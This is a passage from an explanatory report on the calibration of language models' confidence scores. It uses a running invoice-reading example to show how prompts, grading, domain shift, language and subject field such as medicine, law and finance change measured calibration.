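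Rescaling can't undo the effect, because the ranking of the answers also changes. AUROC for token confidence was higher in the original prompt in all 20 settings. On average, it rose from well below the AUROC for verbalized confidence, which stayed at 0.702, to above it.

The bare question is an extreme starting point. Switching from the short-guess instruction to the original prompt instead moved the gap in ECE by only 0.113, and no reversal was statistically clear. The effect was also small for four of the five models when they answered multiple-choice questions with a letter. But the effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before answering.

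Grading can matter as much as the prompt. When Kim and Kang required an exact match with the reference answer, the gap in ECE between the token score and the stated confidence changed by 0.181 with the bare question but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. Stricter grading lowers accuracy, which brings it closer to a token score that was too low and further from a stated confidence that was too high. If both scores were too high, both ECEs rise by a similar amount and the gap barely changes.

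Stated confidence also depended on wording. Kim and Kang gave the models ready-made answers and let them write only the probability. On one question set, the models gave a correct answer in its standard form 0.114 more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. Across all sets, they gave a correct answer only 0.056 more than a plausible wrong one. When a model had answered a question wrong, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one.

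If the invoice company uses token confidence to decide whether to accept an entry, it should compute the score with the prompt that produced the entry. An interface that returns logprobs with the answer does this automatically. A researcher who scores stored answers with an open model has to choose which prompt to put before them, and a published figure may be based on a different prompt. If the company uses one model to check totals that another model extracted, it needs a separate threshold, because a model tends to give lower token scores to answers it didn't produce.

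### Verbalized confidence on recent models

Practical advice used to favour token confidence where it was available. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argues that this advice no longer holds for recent proprietary models. The study covers up to 18 models that judge the quality of texts, which is a common way to evaluate other models' output.

Hsiao had ten proprietary models judge whether a source supports a claim, on 2,700 examples. With the basic prompt, which described what each range of confidence means, each model gave a true-or-false verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao then added a warning that the model had been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and had the model reason before its verdict, either freely or by arguing both sides. Hsiao measured calibration error with a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of answers.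 For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the error fell from 8.9% to 3.8% according to the calibration plot, or from 9.1% to 3.3% according to the main results table. When the models argued both sides, the error fell for all ten, though only from 13.1% to 11.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the warning, which alone reduced Sonnet 4.5's error to 4.2%. Arguing both sides without the warning barely changed the average error, and for GPT-5.4 the warning worked better alone (7.1%) than combined with arguing both sides (9.1%). The full prompt lowered older models' accuracy, averaged over true and false items, by a mean of 1.8 percentage points and raised newer models' by 0.7.

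Every model got the same warning, regardless of its record. The warning helped because these models were overconfident on these tasks. It would probably worsen the calibration of a model that is underconfident on a deployer's questions. Adding the warning also changes the measurement protocol, so a developer's figure obtained without it no longer applies.

Hsiao compared verbalized confidence with token confidence in a separate, narrower experiment, which could be run only on four GPT models that return logprobs, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4. The models judged news summaries that experts had also rated. The token method had the model give a rating, then averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities. Hsiao measured how closely each score's ranking of the summaries matched the experts', and how well that match held up on criteria where the experts disagreed. Token confidence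 held up better on the two older models, and verbalized confidence on the two newer ones.

This reverses the earlier advice for one model family and one kind of task. It does not show that verbalized confidence is better calibrated, because agreement with experts' rankings is closer to a measure of discrimination. The prompts also differed. The token method used a rating scale and the verbalized method used a true-or-false question, so the type of score was not the only difference between them. Hsiao also leaves out tasks with a checkable answer, such as reading the total on an invoice. In Kim and Kang's tests of small open models, token confidence did better when the researchers read it in the original prompt. Neither result shows which score the invoice company should use, but it can collect both from the same answers at little extra cost if its provider supplies logprobs.

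### What to write down before measuring

Kim and Kang turn their results into a checklist for published studies. A deployer needs a similar record for its own use, and should complete it before looking at any results, because otherwise it is tempting to keep the protocol that gives the best figure. For the invoice company it might look like this:

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and settings | Exact version, reasoning effort, temperature |
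| Prompt | Full text, including the system prompt and the request for confidence |
| Answer to score | The invoice total only, as the model wrote it |
| Token confidence | Geometric mean over the tokens of the total, read in the prompt that produced it |
| Verbalized confidence | Whole number from 0 to 100, stated after the answer, no warning against overconfidence |
| Consistency score | Five samples to choose the total, five more to measure its frequency |
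| Grading | Right if the amount and currency match the clerk's entry, whatever the formatting |
| Missing scores | Count them and send those invoices to the clerk |
| Error measures | ECE with ten equal-width bins, Brier score, AUROC, accuracy above 0.9 |

Missing scores can distort a comparison. When Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for its confidence on 50 GPQA questions, it gave a usable number for 39, and those questions were easier than the full set. The treatment of ties also matters, especially when a score has few distinct values. Merdjanovska and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of answers a system rejects, and found that consistency scores ranked best or worst depending on whether they joined the points with steps or straight lines. They recommend steps, because a threshold can't accept only part of a group of tied answers.

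## What a change of domain does to calibration

Even if the invoice company copies a developer's measurement protocol in every other detail, it will still use the model on different questions. A difference between the developer's questions and the deployer's is called a domain shift.

### When calibration carries over

Calibration carries over from one domain to another if the share of right answers at each confidence level is the same in both. In symbols, for every confidence p that the model gives,

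P(right | confidence = p) on the developer's questions = P(right | confidence = p) in use.

The two domains may still have different numbers of answers at each level. That can change ECE, as in the earlier invoice example, but the gap between confidence and accuracy at each level stays the same.

A change in the mix of questions can easily break this condition. Suppose a model reads totals from two kinds of invoice and gives every total a confidence of 0.8. It is correct on 90% of clean digital invoices (kind A) and 60% of photographed paper invoices (kind B). The developer tests it on 600 invoices, two thirds of them kind A. The company also has 600 invoices, but only a quarter of them are kind A.

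| | Developer's test | Company's invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A: documents | 400 | 150 |
| Kind A: right | 360 | 135 |
| Kind B: documents | 200 | 450 |
| Kind B: right | 120 | 270 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 67.5% |
| Mean confidence | 80% | 80% |

The developer correctly reports perfect calibration, but the model is overconfident by 12.5 points when the company uses it, even though it answers no question worse than before.

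The model was already miscalibrated on each kind of document in the developer's test. Its confidence of 0.8 was 10 points too low for kind A and 20 points too high for kind B, but the errors cancelled because the test had twice as many documents of kind A. If the model had given 0.9 to kind A and 0.6 to kind B, it would have been calibrated on any mixture of the two. Deployers can therefore judge much better what will carry over when a developer reports calibration separately for each kind of question than when it reports only the average.

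### Reweighting the developer's results

If the developer releases its result for each test question, the company can work out the 67.5% without checking any invoices. It counts its invoices of each kind, then weights each of the developer's results by the kind's share of the company's invoices divided by the kind's share of the developer's test. The weight is 0.25 / 0.667 = 0.375 for kind A and 0.75 / 0.333 = 2.25 for kind B.

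The 360 right answers of kind A then count as 360 × 0.375 = 135, and the 120 of kind B as 120 × 2.25 = 270. The weighted accuracy is therefore 405 out of 600, or 67.5%. If the model gave more than one confidence level, the company would use the weighted results to calculate each bin's size, accuracy and mean confidence, and then calculate ECE from those.

*Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) proves in general that the calibration loss on the new inputs equals the weighted loss on the old ones. The proof assumes covariate shift: inputs may become more or less common, but the probability that a given answer to a given input is right stays the same. A fixed model's chance of being right on any given input then also stays the same.

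Real questions aren't labelled A or B, so the weights have to be estimated. *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) estimates them with a classifier trained to predict which of the two sets an input comes from. In the example, the pooled documents of kind A include 150 from the company and 400 from the developer, so the odds that one comes from the company are 150 to 400, or 0.375, which is its weight. For kind B, the odds are 450 to 200, or 2.25. The odds equal the weights here because the two sets are the same size.

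Reweighting makes the estimate less precise, because the estimate then relies heavily on the 200 documents of kind B. By a common rule of thumb (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), the 600 weighted results give about as much precision as 337 unweighted ones.

Reweighting fails if the company has a kind of question that the developer never tested. Suppose a fifth of its invoices are handwritten and the developer's test had none. Computing a weight for handwritten invoices would require dividing by zero. If accuracy on the other four fifths is 67.5%, overall accuracy could be anywhere from 54% to 74%, depending on the model's accuracy on the handwritten ones. The problem is worse if the developer measured calibration on exam questions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A classifier could separate exam questions from invoices perfectly, so no weights could make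 one set resemble the other.

Reweighting also fails if accuracy changes within a kind. If the company's photographs are blurrier than the developer's, and the model reads only 50% of them correctly, true accuracy falls to 60%. The reweighted estimate is still 67.5%, and the company would have to check some of its own invoices to discover the error.

### Why harder questions bring overconfidence

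The example is extreme because the model gives easy and hard documents the same confidence. Real models lower their confidence on harder questions, but usually not by enough, so they tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists found this pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

Michael and colleagues tested the calibration of 11 language models in a preregistered study, meaning they committed to an analysis plan in advance. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether a given answer was true or made up. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did very well, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

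These sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built another, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty varies. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the actual probability for any guess. On the hardest items, with a margin of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, with a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 percentage points between the two, but stated confidence rose by only 46.

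Michael and colleagues favour a statistical explanation, in which difficulty affects accuracy directly but confidence is only a noisy signal of accuracy. When questions get harder, confidence therefore falls less than accuracy, and overconfidence grows. This explanation doesn't assume that the model has a self-flattering bias, and it also applies to people.

The effect was much weaker in the five models marketed as reasoning models. Their average ECE on LifeEval was 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models, although their guesses were about equally likely to be right (54.2% for reasoning models and 52.8% for chat models). Michael and colleagues also measured how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. For a model that guesses as well as possible, a slope of 0 means its confidence fully adjusts to difficulty, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't adjust at all. The average slope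 was 0.168 for reasoning models and 0.732 for chat models. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996, so its confidence was about as unresponsive to difficulty as the constant 0.8 in the example.

The result for reasoning models may be too favourable for a deployer to rely on. A margin of one year is obviously harder than a margin of 20, but an invoice with a misleading layout may not look difficult. Some of the models may also have seen the life tables in training. The reasoning models tended to be larger, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference.

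Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a similar pattern in smaller open reasoning models. Across 36 combinations of model and question set, calibration error grew substantially as accuracy fell, for both token confidence and verbalized confidence. The average ECE of token confidence was 0.10 on mathematics and 0.29 on factual and science questions, and that of verbalized confidence was 0.14 and 0.40. These differences are large, though the comparison is not exact because three of the nine models were tested only on mathematics.

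If a company's documents are harder than the developer's, the model will therefore probably be overconfident, and a confidence threshold will let through more errors than one would expect from the developer's figure. If the documents are easier, the more likely problem is that clerks will check many entries that were right.

### Confidence trained on one subject

Difficulty alone does not determine how calibration changes in a new domain. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reported an early case in which most errors went the other way. They trained a model with 52 billion parameters to predict, from a question alone, whether it would answer correctly. The training questions were all trivia. For each one, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target.

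The model's predictions of its own success were very well calibrated on new trivia questions, with a Brier score of 0.151. On LAMBADA, where the task is to complete a passage from a story, the score was 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 50%. The model gave nearly all the LAMBADA passages a low chance of success, including many that it went on to complete correctly. When Kadavath and colleagues added LAMBADA, arithmetic and programming to the training, the LAMBADA score improved to 0.108.

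The arithmetic results show that a confidence score can still rank problems well in a new domain when it is no longer well calibrated. With training on trivia alone, the predictions did very well at separating the problems the model could solve from the rest (AUROC 0.928), but their Brier score was 0.194. After the broader training, AUROC rose only to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042. A change of domain can also weaken the ranking. On LAMBADA, AUROC was only 0.606 before the broader training, and *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5, no better than chance, on very difficult biomedical questions.

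Outside the training domain, the predictions were mostly underconfident. This does not contradict the hard-easy effect, because the predictions come from a component that had learned what an answerable trivia question looks like, and a story passage looks quite different. But a deployer can't assume that every new domain brings overconfidence. The direction of the error can also depend on the training. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems that appeared in neither training mix, the model was mostly underconfident after training on trivia and overconfident after the broader training.

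More recent training methods reduce the problem without removing it. *CALIBER* trains a reasoning model on mathematics problems only, rewarding it for accurate confidence. The results below are for the confidence the models state after answering.

| Questions | Accuracy, 7B model | ECE, 7B model | Accuracy, 30B model | ECE, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, as in training | 78.0% | 0.028 | 81.7% | 0.022 |
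| TriviaQA (trivia) | 63.0% | 0.082 | 57.0% | 0.111 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 38.2% | 0.093 | 58.0% | 0.025 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 5.0% | 0.296 | 4.9% | 0.399 |

The training lowered ECE on all four sets, so some of the benefit carried over. But a developer that published only the 7B model's mathematics figure would report an error about a tenth as large as the model's error on SimpleQA. Nearly all of the SimpleQA error must be overconfidence, because a model that is right 5% of the time has almost no room to be underconfident. The mathematics figures also slightly understate the error, because the researchers used the same mathematics test to choose which version of each model to report.

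The 30B model is equally accurate on TriviaQA and GPQA, but its ECE is more than four times as high on TriviaQA. A model's accuracy in a new domain is therefore not enough to predict its calibration there. One possible reason for the gap is that GPQA, like mathematics, requires working through a problem, while trivia depends on recall. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found the same pattern in Qwen3-8B. After calibration training on mathematics, the model was well calibrated on a mathematics competition but poorly calibrated on factual questions.

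Calibration also varies with the type of task in commercial models. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence after answering. Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of 0.077 on trivia, 0.108 on mathematics and 0.472 on logic puzzles. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 0.194, 0.315 and 0.286. Kale limited each output to 450 tokens, which may have cut off some puzzle solutions and made the models look worse than in normal use. Even so, a deployer with logic problems would have learned very little from the trivia figures, which favoured Sonnet 4.6, the worse calibrated model on the puzzles.

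### The same questions in another language

The invoice company might expand into a country where its suppliers write in another language. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of language by testing 25 open models on versions of the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Other developers had fine-tuned these models to choose among options and give a probability for each. Software uses such models to route requests or block harmful ones.

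Every model lost accuracy in every language, by an average of 3.5 percentage points, but confidence fell by only 1.8 points. To see what this means for a deployer, Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold for each model so that its English answers above the threshold were 95% accurate, then applied the same threshold to the other languages.

| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
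|---|---|---|---|
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

In Tamil, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 10%, even though the models accepted a smaller share of answers (80% instead of 85%). Raising the threshold enough to restore 95% accuracy would have left only 60% of the Tamil answers above it. The confidence scores were also worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with AUROC falling from 0.895 to 0.853.

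Reweighting the English results could not have predicted any of this, because accuracy changed within each kind of question. The questions have the same content in each language, so the mix of subjects is the same and every weight would be 1.

The averages combine tasks with very different results. On reasoning questions, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so calibration hardly changed. On safety questions, accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but confidence fell by only 1.3. On safety questions in Swahili, overconfidence grew by 11.6 points.

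How much accuracy a model loses also depends heavily on its base model. The eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points in Tamil, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. One developer had a model in each group, and its Qwen3.8 model lost 15.0 points while the other lost 3.0. A deployer can learn more from knowing a product's base model than from its rank on an English leaderboard.

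A deployer who saves money by having a language model translate an English test may overestimate accuracy in the new language. Du and colleagues gave 25 models the same questions in a human translation and in a translation by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 12. On a set that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the models scored 91.2% in English, 87.1% on the machine translation and 81.2% on the human one. Machine translations probably stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier than what people write. The company's suppliers write their own invoices, so it should test on those.

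Kale found that a change in subject matter can harm calibration more than a change of language. Translating the trivia questions into Marathi, an Indian language, barely affected the calibration of GPT-5.4 but raised the ECE of Sonnet 4.6 from 0.077 to 0.122. Kale also had native speakers write 201 questions about local events from Marathi news. On these, ECE was 0.287 for GPT-5.4 and 0.255 for Sonnet 4.6. Kale points out that locality isn't the only difference between the two sets, because news is a different kind of subject from trivia and people graded the local answers by hand, with partial credit. The experiment therefore can't isolate the effect of local knowledge, but a deployer with local questions faces all of these differences together.

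### Questions about a changed world

The model can read a total printed on an invoice regardless of when it was trained. But if the company also asks it who owns a supplier, the owner may have changed since the training data ended, and the model can give the outdated answer as confidently as when that answer was correct.

Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's confidence can help detect outdated answers. They collected 3,511 questions about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners, and used dated records to find which answers had changed after each model's training cutoff. In six open models, measures of uncertainty, consistency and likely correctness identified the changed facts with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing.

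The models' internal activations did contain some of this information, since a simple classifier that read them detected changed facts with an AUROC between 0.80 and 0.93. But a deployer who uses a model through a commercial interface can't normally see those activations, and the ordinary confidence scores don't reflect them. The six models have training cutoffs between 2022 and 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

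For some tasks, the cutoff causes a different error, in which the model treats what was not in its training data as false. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) had language models check whether the references in scientific papers were genuine. Most of the models flagged too many real papers that had appeared after their training cutoff. A prompt that stated the cutoff reduced these false alarms, but mostly because the models then gave no verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an ECE of just 0.041 on the main test, but nearly all the genuine papers in that test date from 2021 to 2023, so the figure is a poor guide for a journal that checks mostly recent references.

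Forecasts of events seem less sensitive to the cutoff. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) asked models for probabilities on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. The Brier scores of four Claude models were slightly better for events from mid-2025 onwards (0.183 to 0.192) than for events up to the end of 2024 (0.196 to 0.220).

This is weaker evidence of stability than it looks. The researchers list training cutoffs after the start of the later period for three of the four models, so some of its outcomes could have been in their training data. Only Claude Opus 4.1, with a cutoff of March 2025, avoids this problem, and its Brier score also improved, from 0.211 to 0.183. But Brier scores depend on how predictable the events are, and the two periods contain different events. The kind of event mattered more than the date. On the later questions, Opus 4.1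 scored 0.123 on weather and 0.205 on sports, a difference about three times as large as the one between periods.

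## Evidence from medicine and other professional fields

Ideally, a deployer in a specialised field would find a calibration study on questions like its own. Medicine has the most such studies, but few of them come close to clinical work. Of the 78 studies reviewed in *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026), 67% used only benchmarks or past records, 22% simulated a workflow, and 11% took place in real clinical settings. Much of the calibration evidence likewise comes from exam questions.

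### Medical exam questions

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested 12 models on 1,965 multiple-choice questions. These were 655 questions from 2023 licensing exams in five specialties, plus two rewordings of each. Each model had to split its confidence, totaling 100%, among the four options. The strongest models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

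Omar and colleagues report correlations and average confidence but no calibration error. Their main result is that less accurate models tended to be more confident in their correct answers (r = −0.40). This is a comparison across models, so a deployer can't use it to judge how well calibrated any one model is. The averages do allow a rough check, because expected calibration error can't be smaller than the difference between mean confidence and accuracy.

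| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence minus accuracy (points) | Confidence when right minus when wrong (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 63.0% | −10.8 | +5.4 |
| Qwen2-72B | 57.8% | 57.7% | −0.1 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 75.5% | +29.5 | −2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 82.3% | +33.3 | −1.3 |

The two weaker models were severely overconfident, but GPT-4o was underconfident. Qwen2-72B's mean confidence matched its accuracy almost exactly. However, its confidence was hardly higher when it was right than when it was wrong, much like the constant 0.7 in the invoice example.

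*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) measured the calibration of nine models in mid-2024 on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each model answered with a letter and a confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also recorded the token probability of the letter. They used the Brier score, AUROC and an adaptive calibration error, a variant of ECE that adjusts its bins to the distribution of the scores. Calibration error was below 10% for GPT-4o, but among smaller models it was over 20% for Llama 3.1 8B and over 40% for Phi-3-Mini.

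GPT-4o's low error is less useful than it looks, because the model got 89% of the questions right and a constant confidence of 0.89 would have had a Brier score of about 0.10. Its stated confidence also scored 0.10, and its token confidence scored 0.09. Token confidence was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.87 compared with 0.70 for stated confidence. With the best threshold for token confidence, 98% of answers above the threshold were right, compared with 66% of those below. Bentegeac and colleagues chose that threshold on the same questions, which slightly overstates how well it works. The threshold also rounds to 100%, so a deployer would need the unrounded probabilities to use it.

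Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested six newer models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions at medical-school level from the MedMCQA dataset. They had each model explain and give its answer, then asked it in a second prompt to rate its confidence in that answer from 0 to 100. Averaged over 20 specialties, ECE was 0.060 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.063 for GPT-5, 0.094 for Gemini 2.5 and 0.127 for GPT-4o.

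Averaged across models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, where the models were overconfident. This is a fairly clean comparison of subjects because the prompt, format and models were the same for every specialty. However, Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and each figure is uncertain because it rests on only 100 questions. The study also separates the effect of model age from that of question choice, since GPT-5 had half GPT-4o's calibration error on the same questions.

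Boie and colleagues write that an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.10 means confidently wrong recommendations in at least one decision in ten. This doesn't follow, because underconfidence also raises ECE.

### Images, radiology reports and patient records

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 94 multiple-choice cases from the teaching website of the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine. The models saw the images, the patient's age and sex, and a line of history, and answered each case 20 times. The table gives ECE for three scores: the confidence stated in the first answer, the share of the 20 answers that match the most common one, and a combination of agreement and stated confidence.

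| Model | Accuracy, first answer | ECE, stated | ECE, agreement | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 0.208 | 0.168 | 0.122 |
| GPT-5 | 67.0% | 0.176 | 0.206 | 0.098 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.9% | 0.340 | 0.304 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | 0.468 | 0.413 | 0.356 |

The combined score multiplies an answer's share of the samples by its mean stated confidence. If 12 of 20 answers agree, with a mean stated confidence of 80%, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Multiplying two numbers below 1 gives a result lower than either, which helps when models are overconfident, as they were here, but would hurt calibration for an underconfident model. Han and colleagues devised the score on the same cases they used to test it. There were only 94 cases, so the 95% interval for GPT-5's result of 0.098 is wide, from 0.074 to 0.211. Generating 20 answers took GPT-5 nearly half an hour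 per case.

*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (2026) found the same overconfidence beyond this small set, across several model families and datasets of medical image questions, and larger models were no less overconfident.

Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested models on a task closer to hospital work. GPT-4o wrote 2,000 questions that patients might ask about 200 real radiology reports from a Boston hospital. GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered each question twice, once with and once without the patient's personal details, and rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the 12,000 answers on a three-point scale. Its grades matched a radiologist panel's on 90.5% of a sample of 1,200, but the panel read Gemini's reasons before settling disagreements, which probably raised that figure.

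The models' confidence was barely correlated with the grades (0.124 at most). Of the 146 answers with clinically significant errors, 129 (88.4%) had a confidence of 8 or more. (The abstract counts 131 such errors, but the figures for the three models add up to 146.) The models gave almost every answer 8 or more, so that percentage has to be compared with the rate for all answers. For Claude, the published error rates imply that about 97% of all answers had a confidence of 8 or more, compared with 16 of its 26 worst errors (62%). A lower confidence from Claude was therefore a rare but strong warning, although only 10 of the 26 errors had one.

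Shin and colleagues call their finding a calibration deficit, but they report a correlation, which is closer to a measure of discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates better answers from worse ones. GPT-4o mini gave 84% of its answers a confidence score of 9, and 83.9% of its answers got the top grade. If a 9 is read as 90%, the model was overconfident by only about 6 percentage points on average. The larger problem for a hospital is that the score hardly varies.

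*Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) covers the task nearest to clinical use. Open models that a hospital can run on its own computers read the records of 183 patients and answered 1,664 questions, such as whether a patient had received treatment before breast cancer surgery. In the calibration test, 11 models chose among fixed options, and their ECE ranged from 0.039 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.238 for Gemma 3 4B.

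Accuracy did not reliably predict these differences. Llama 3.1 70B was right slightly more often than Llama 3.3 70B (95.7% and 95.0%), but its ECE was 0.123. Its mean confidence was about 83%, compared with 99% for Llama 3.3. If a hospital switched from one version to the other and kept the same confidence threshold, the share of answers sent to a doctor for review could change a lot, even though the error rate would hardly change.

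Real use would still be harder than this test. Saukkoriipi and colleagues did not measure calibration for free-text answers, which clinicians would normally read. They also had an oncologist label the questions twice, two months apart, and dropped the 12.6% on which the two labels differed. Dropping these questions makes the grading more reliable but removes ambiguous cases that a clinic would have to handle.

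### From the exam to the clinic

GPT-4o stated its confidence in four of these studies, with very different results.

| Questions | How GPT-4o stated its confidence | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty exams (Omar and colleagues) | 100% divided among the options | 73.8% | Underconfident by 10.8 points on average |
| US licensing exam (Bentegeac and colleagues) | Number given with the answer | 89% | Adaptive calibration error below 0.10 |
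| Medical-school questions (Boie and colleagues) | Number given in a second prompt | 85.7% | ECE 0.127 |
| Ultrasound cases (Han and colleagues) | Number given with the answer | 43.6% | ECE 0.468 |

The question format probably explains some of this. A model that has to divide 100% among four options is likely to assign some probability to the ones it doesn't favor, which may be why GPT-4o looks cautious on the specialty exams. The ultrasound cases add images and are much harder, so more overconfidence would be expected from the hard-easy effect that Michael and colleagues measured, even if the subject were the same.

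The choice of questions can also change which model looks better calibrated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a marginally lower calibration error than GPT-5 on the medical-school questions (0.060 versus 0.063), but almost twice GPT-5's error on the ultrasound cases (0.340 versus 0.176). A hospital that chose Sonnet for ultrasound because of the exam figures would have chosen the worse calibrated model. The studies also used different settings. Han and colleagues turned on extended reasoning, while Boie and colleagues used the defaults.

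Two of Google's open models give a closer comparison, because MedGemma 27B is a version of Gemma 3 27B adapted to medicine. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found that MedGemma's ECE was 0.026 lower than Gemma's on eight years of the Spanish exam for specialist training. On the Finnish records, MedGemma's ECE was higher, at 0.193 compared with Gemma's 0.045.

The two results are consistent because MedGemma was less confident than Gemma in both studies, by 4.7 points on the exam and by about 22 points on the records. Lower confidence helped on the exam, where Gemma appears to have been overconfident. On the records, Gemma was right 94% of the time and already close to calibrated, so lower confidence made MedGemma badly underconfident. Someone who knew only the exam result would have chosen the worse-calibrated model for the records. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of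 moving from exam to clinic, because language, difficulty and text length also changed. None of these studies keeps the model, prompt, confidence score and grading fixed while changing only the questions, which would be needed to isolate that effect.

Exam questions also differ from clinical ones in that one of the options is always right. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right option with "none of the above" in some questions, and most of the 23 models tested had trouble recognising that the answer was missing. The study measured accuracy and consistency on this task, not calibration. A study of legal citations gives some idea of the effect on calibration.

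### Law, finance, IT support and software

In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna, a 2026 OpenAI model, on a modified version of CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model picks which of five holdings (rulings on a point of law) the court cited it for. Demir replaced the right holding with a wrong one in 1,670 questions and added a "none" option to every question. When no holding was right, the model still picked one 67% of the time, and its overall accuracy fell from 77.6% to 62.1%. In a pilot on questions of this kind, its stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.29. A lawyer who searches for a supporting case can't know in advance that one exists, so a figure from the original CaseHOLD would probably be too favourable.

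*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports how often three chatbots were wrong while stating a confidence of at least 9 out of 10. Meta AI did this in 31.7% of all cases, Perplexity in 15.0% and ChatGPT in 6.7%. The paper says this is not a measure of calibration. A lawyer would also want to know what share of the confident answers were wrong, which requires the number of confident answers.

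In finance, *ICBCBench* (2026) tested systems that search for information and write research reports. Only six combined good accuracy with good calibration, and several, including Grok-3-deepsearch and Qwen-deep-research, had calibration errors above 80%. Calibration error doesn't measure discrimination, which is whether a system is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so these figures can't establish the paper's conclusion that the systems' confidence was essentially uncorrelated with correctness.

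*Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (2025) measures discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The stronger of two models was right on 75.0% of the answers it labeled confident and 54.5% of the others. Calibration can't be measured from these yes-or-no labels unless someone assigns them probabilities to compare with accuracy.

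Grading rules in finance also need checking. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which detects wrong answers to questions about company filings, accepts an answer within 2% of the reference. It also accepts one that differs by a factor of 100 or 1,000, since filings mix percentages with decimals and thousands with millions. That is reasonable for its purpose, but the invoice company could not use the same rule, because it would count a payment of 1,200,000 as a correct reading of 1,200.

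There seems to be no published calibration measurement of a 2026 model on customer service conversations. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) comes nearest, but it covers employees' requests to their own IT department. In May 2026, Gupta had GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two small open models sort 1,000 tickets into eight categories, with and without examples in the prompt. ECE for stated confidence ranged from 0.332 to 0.594. With examples, GPT-4o mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.0 and classified 45.9% correctly.

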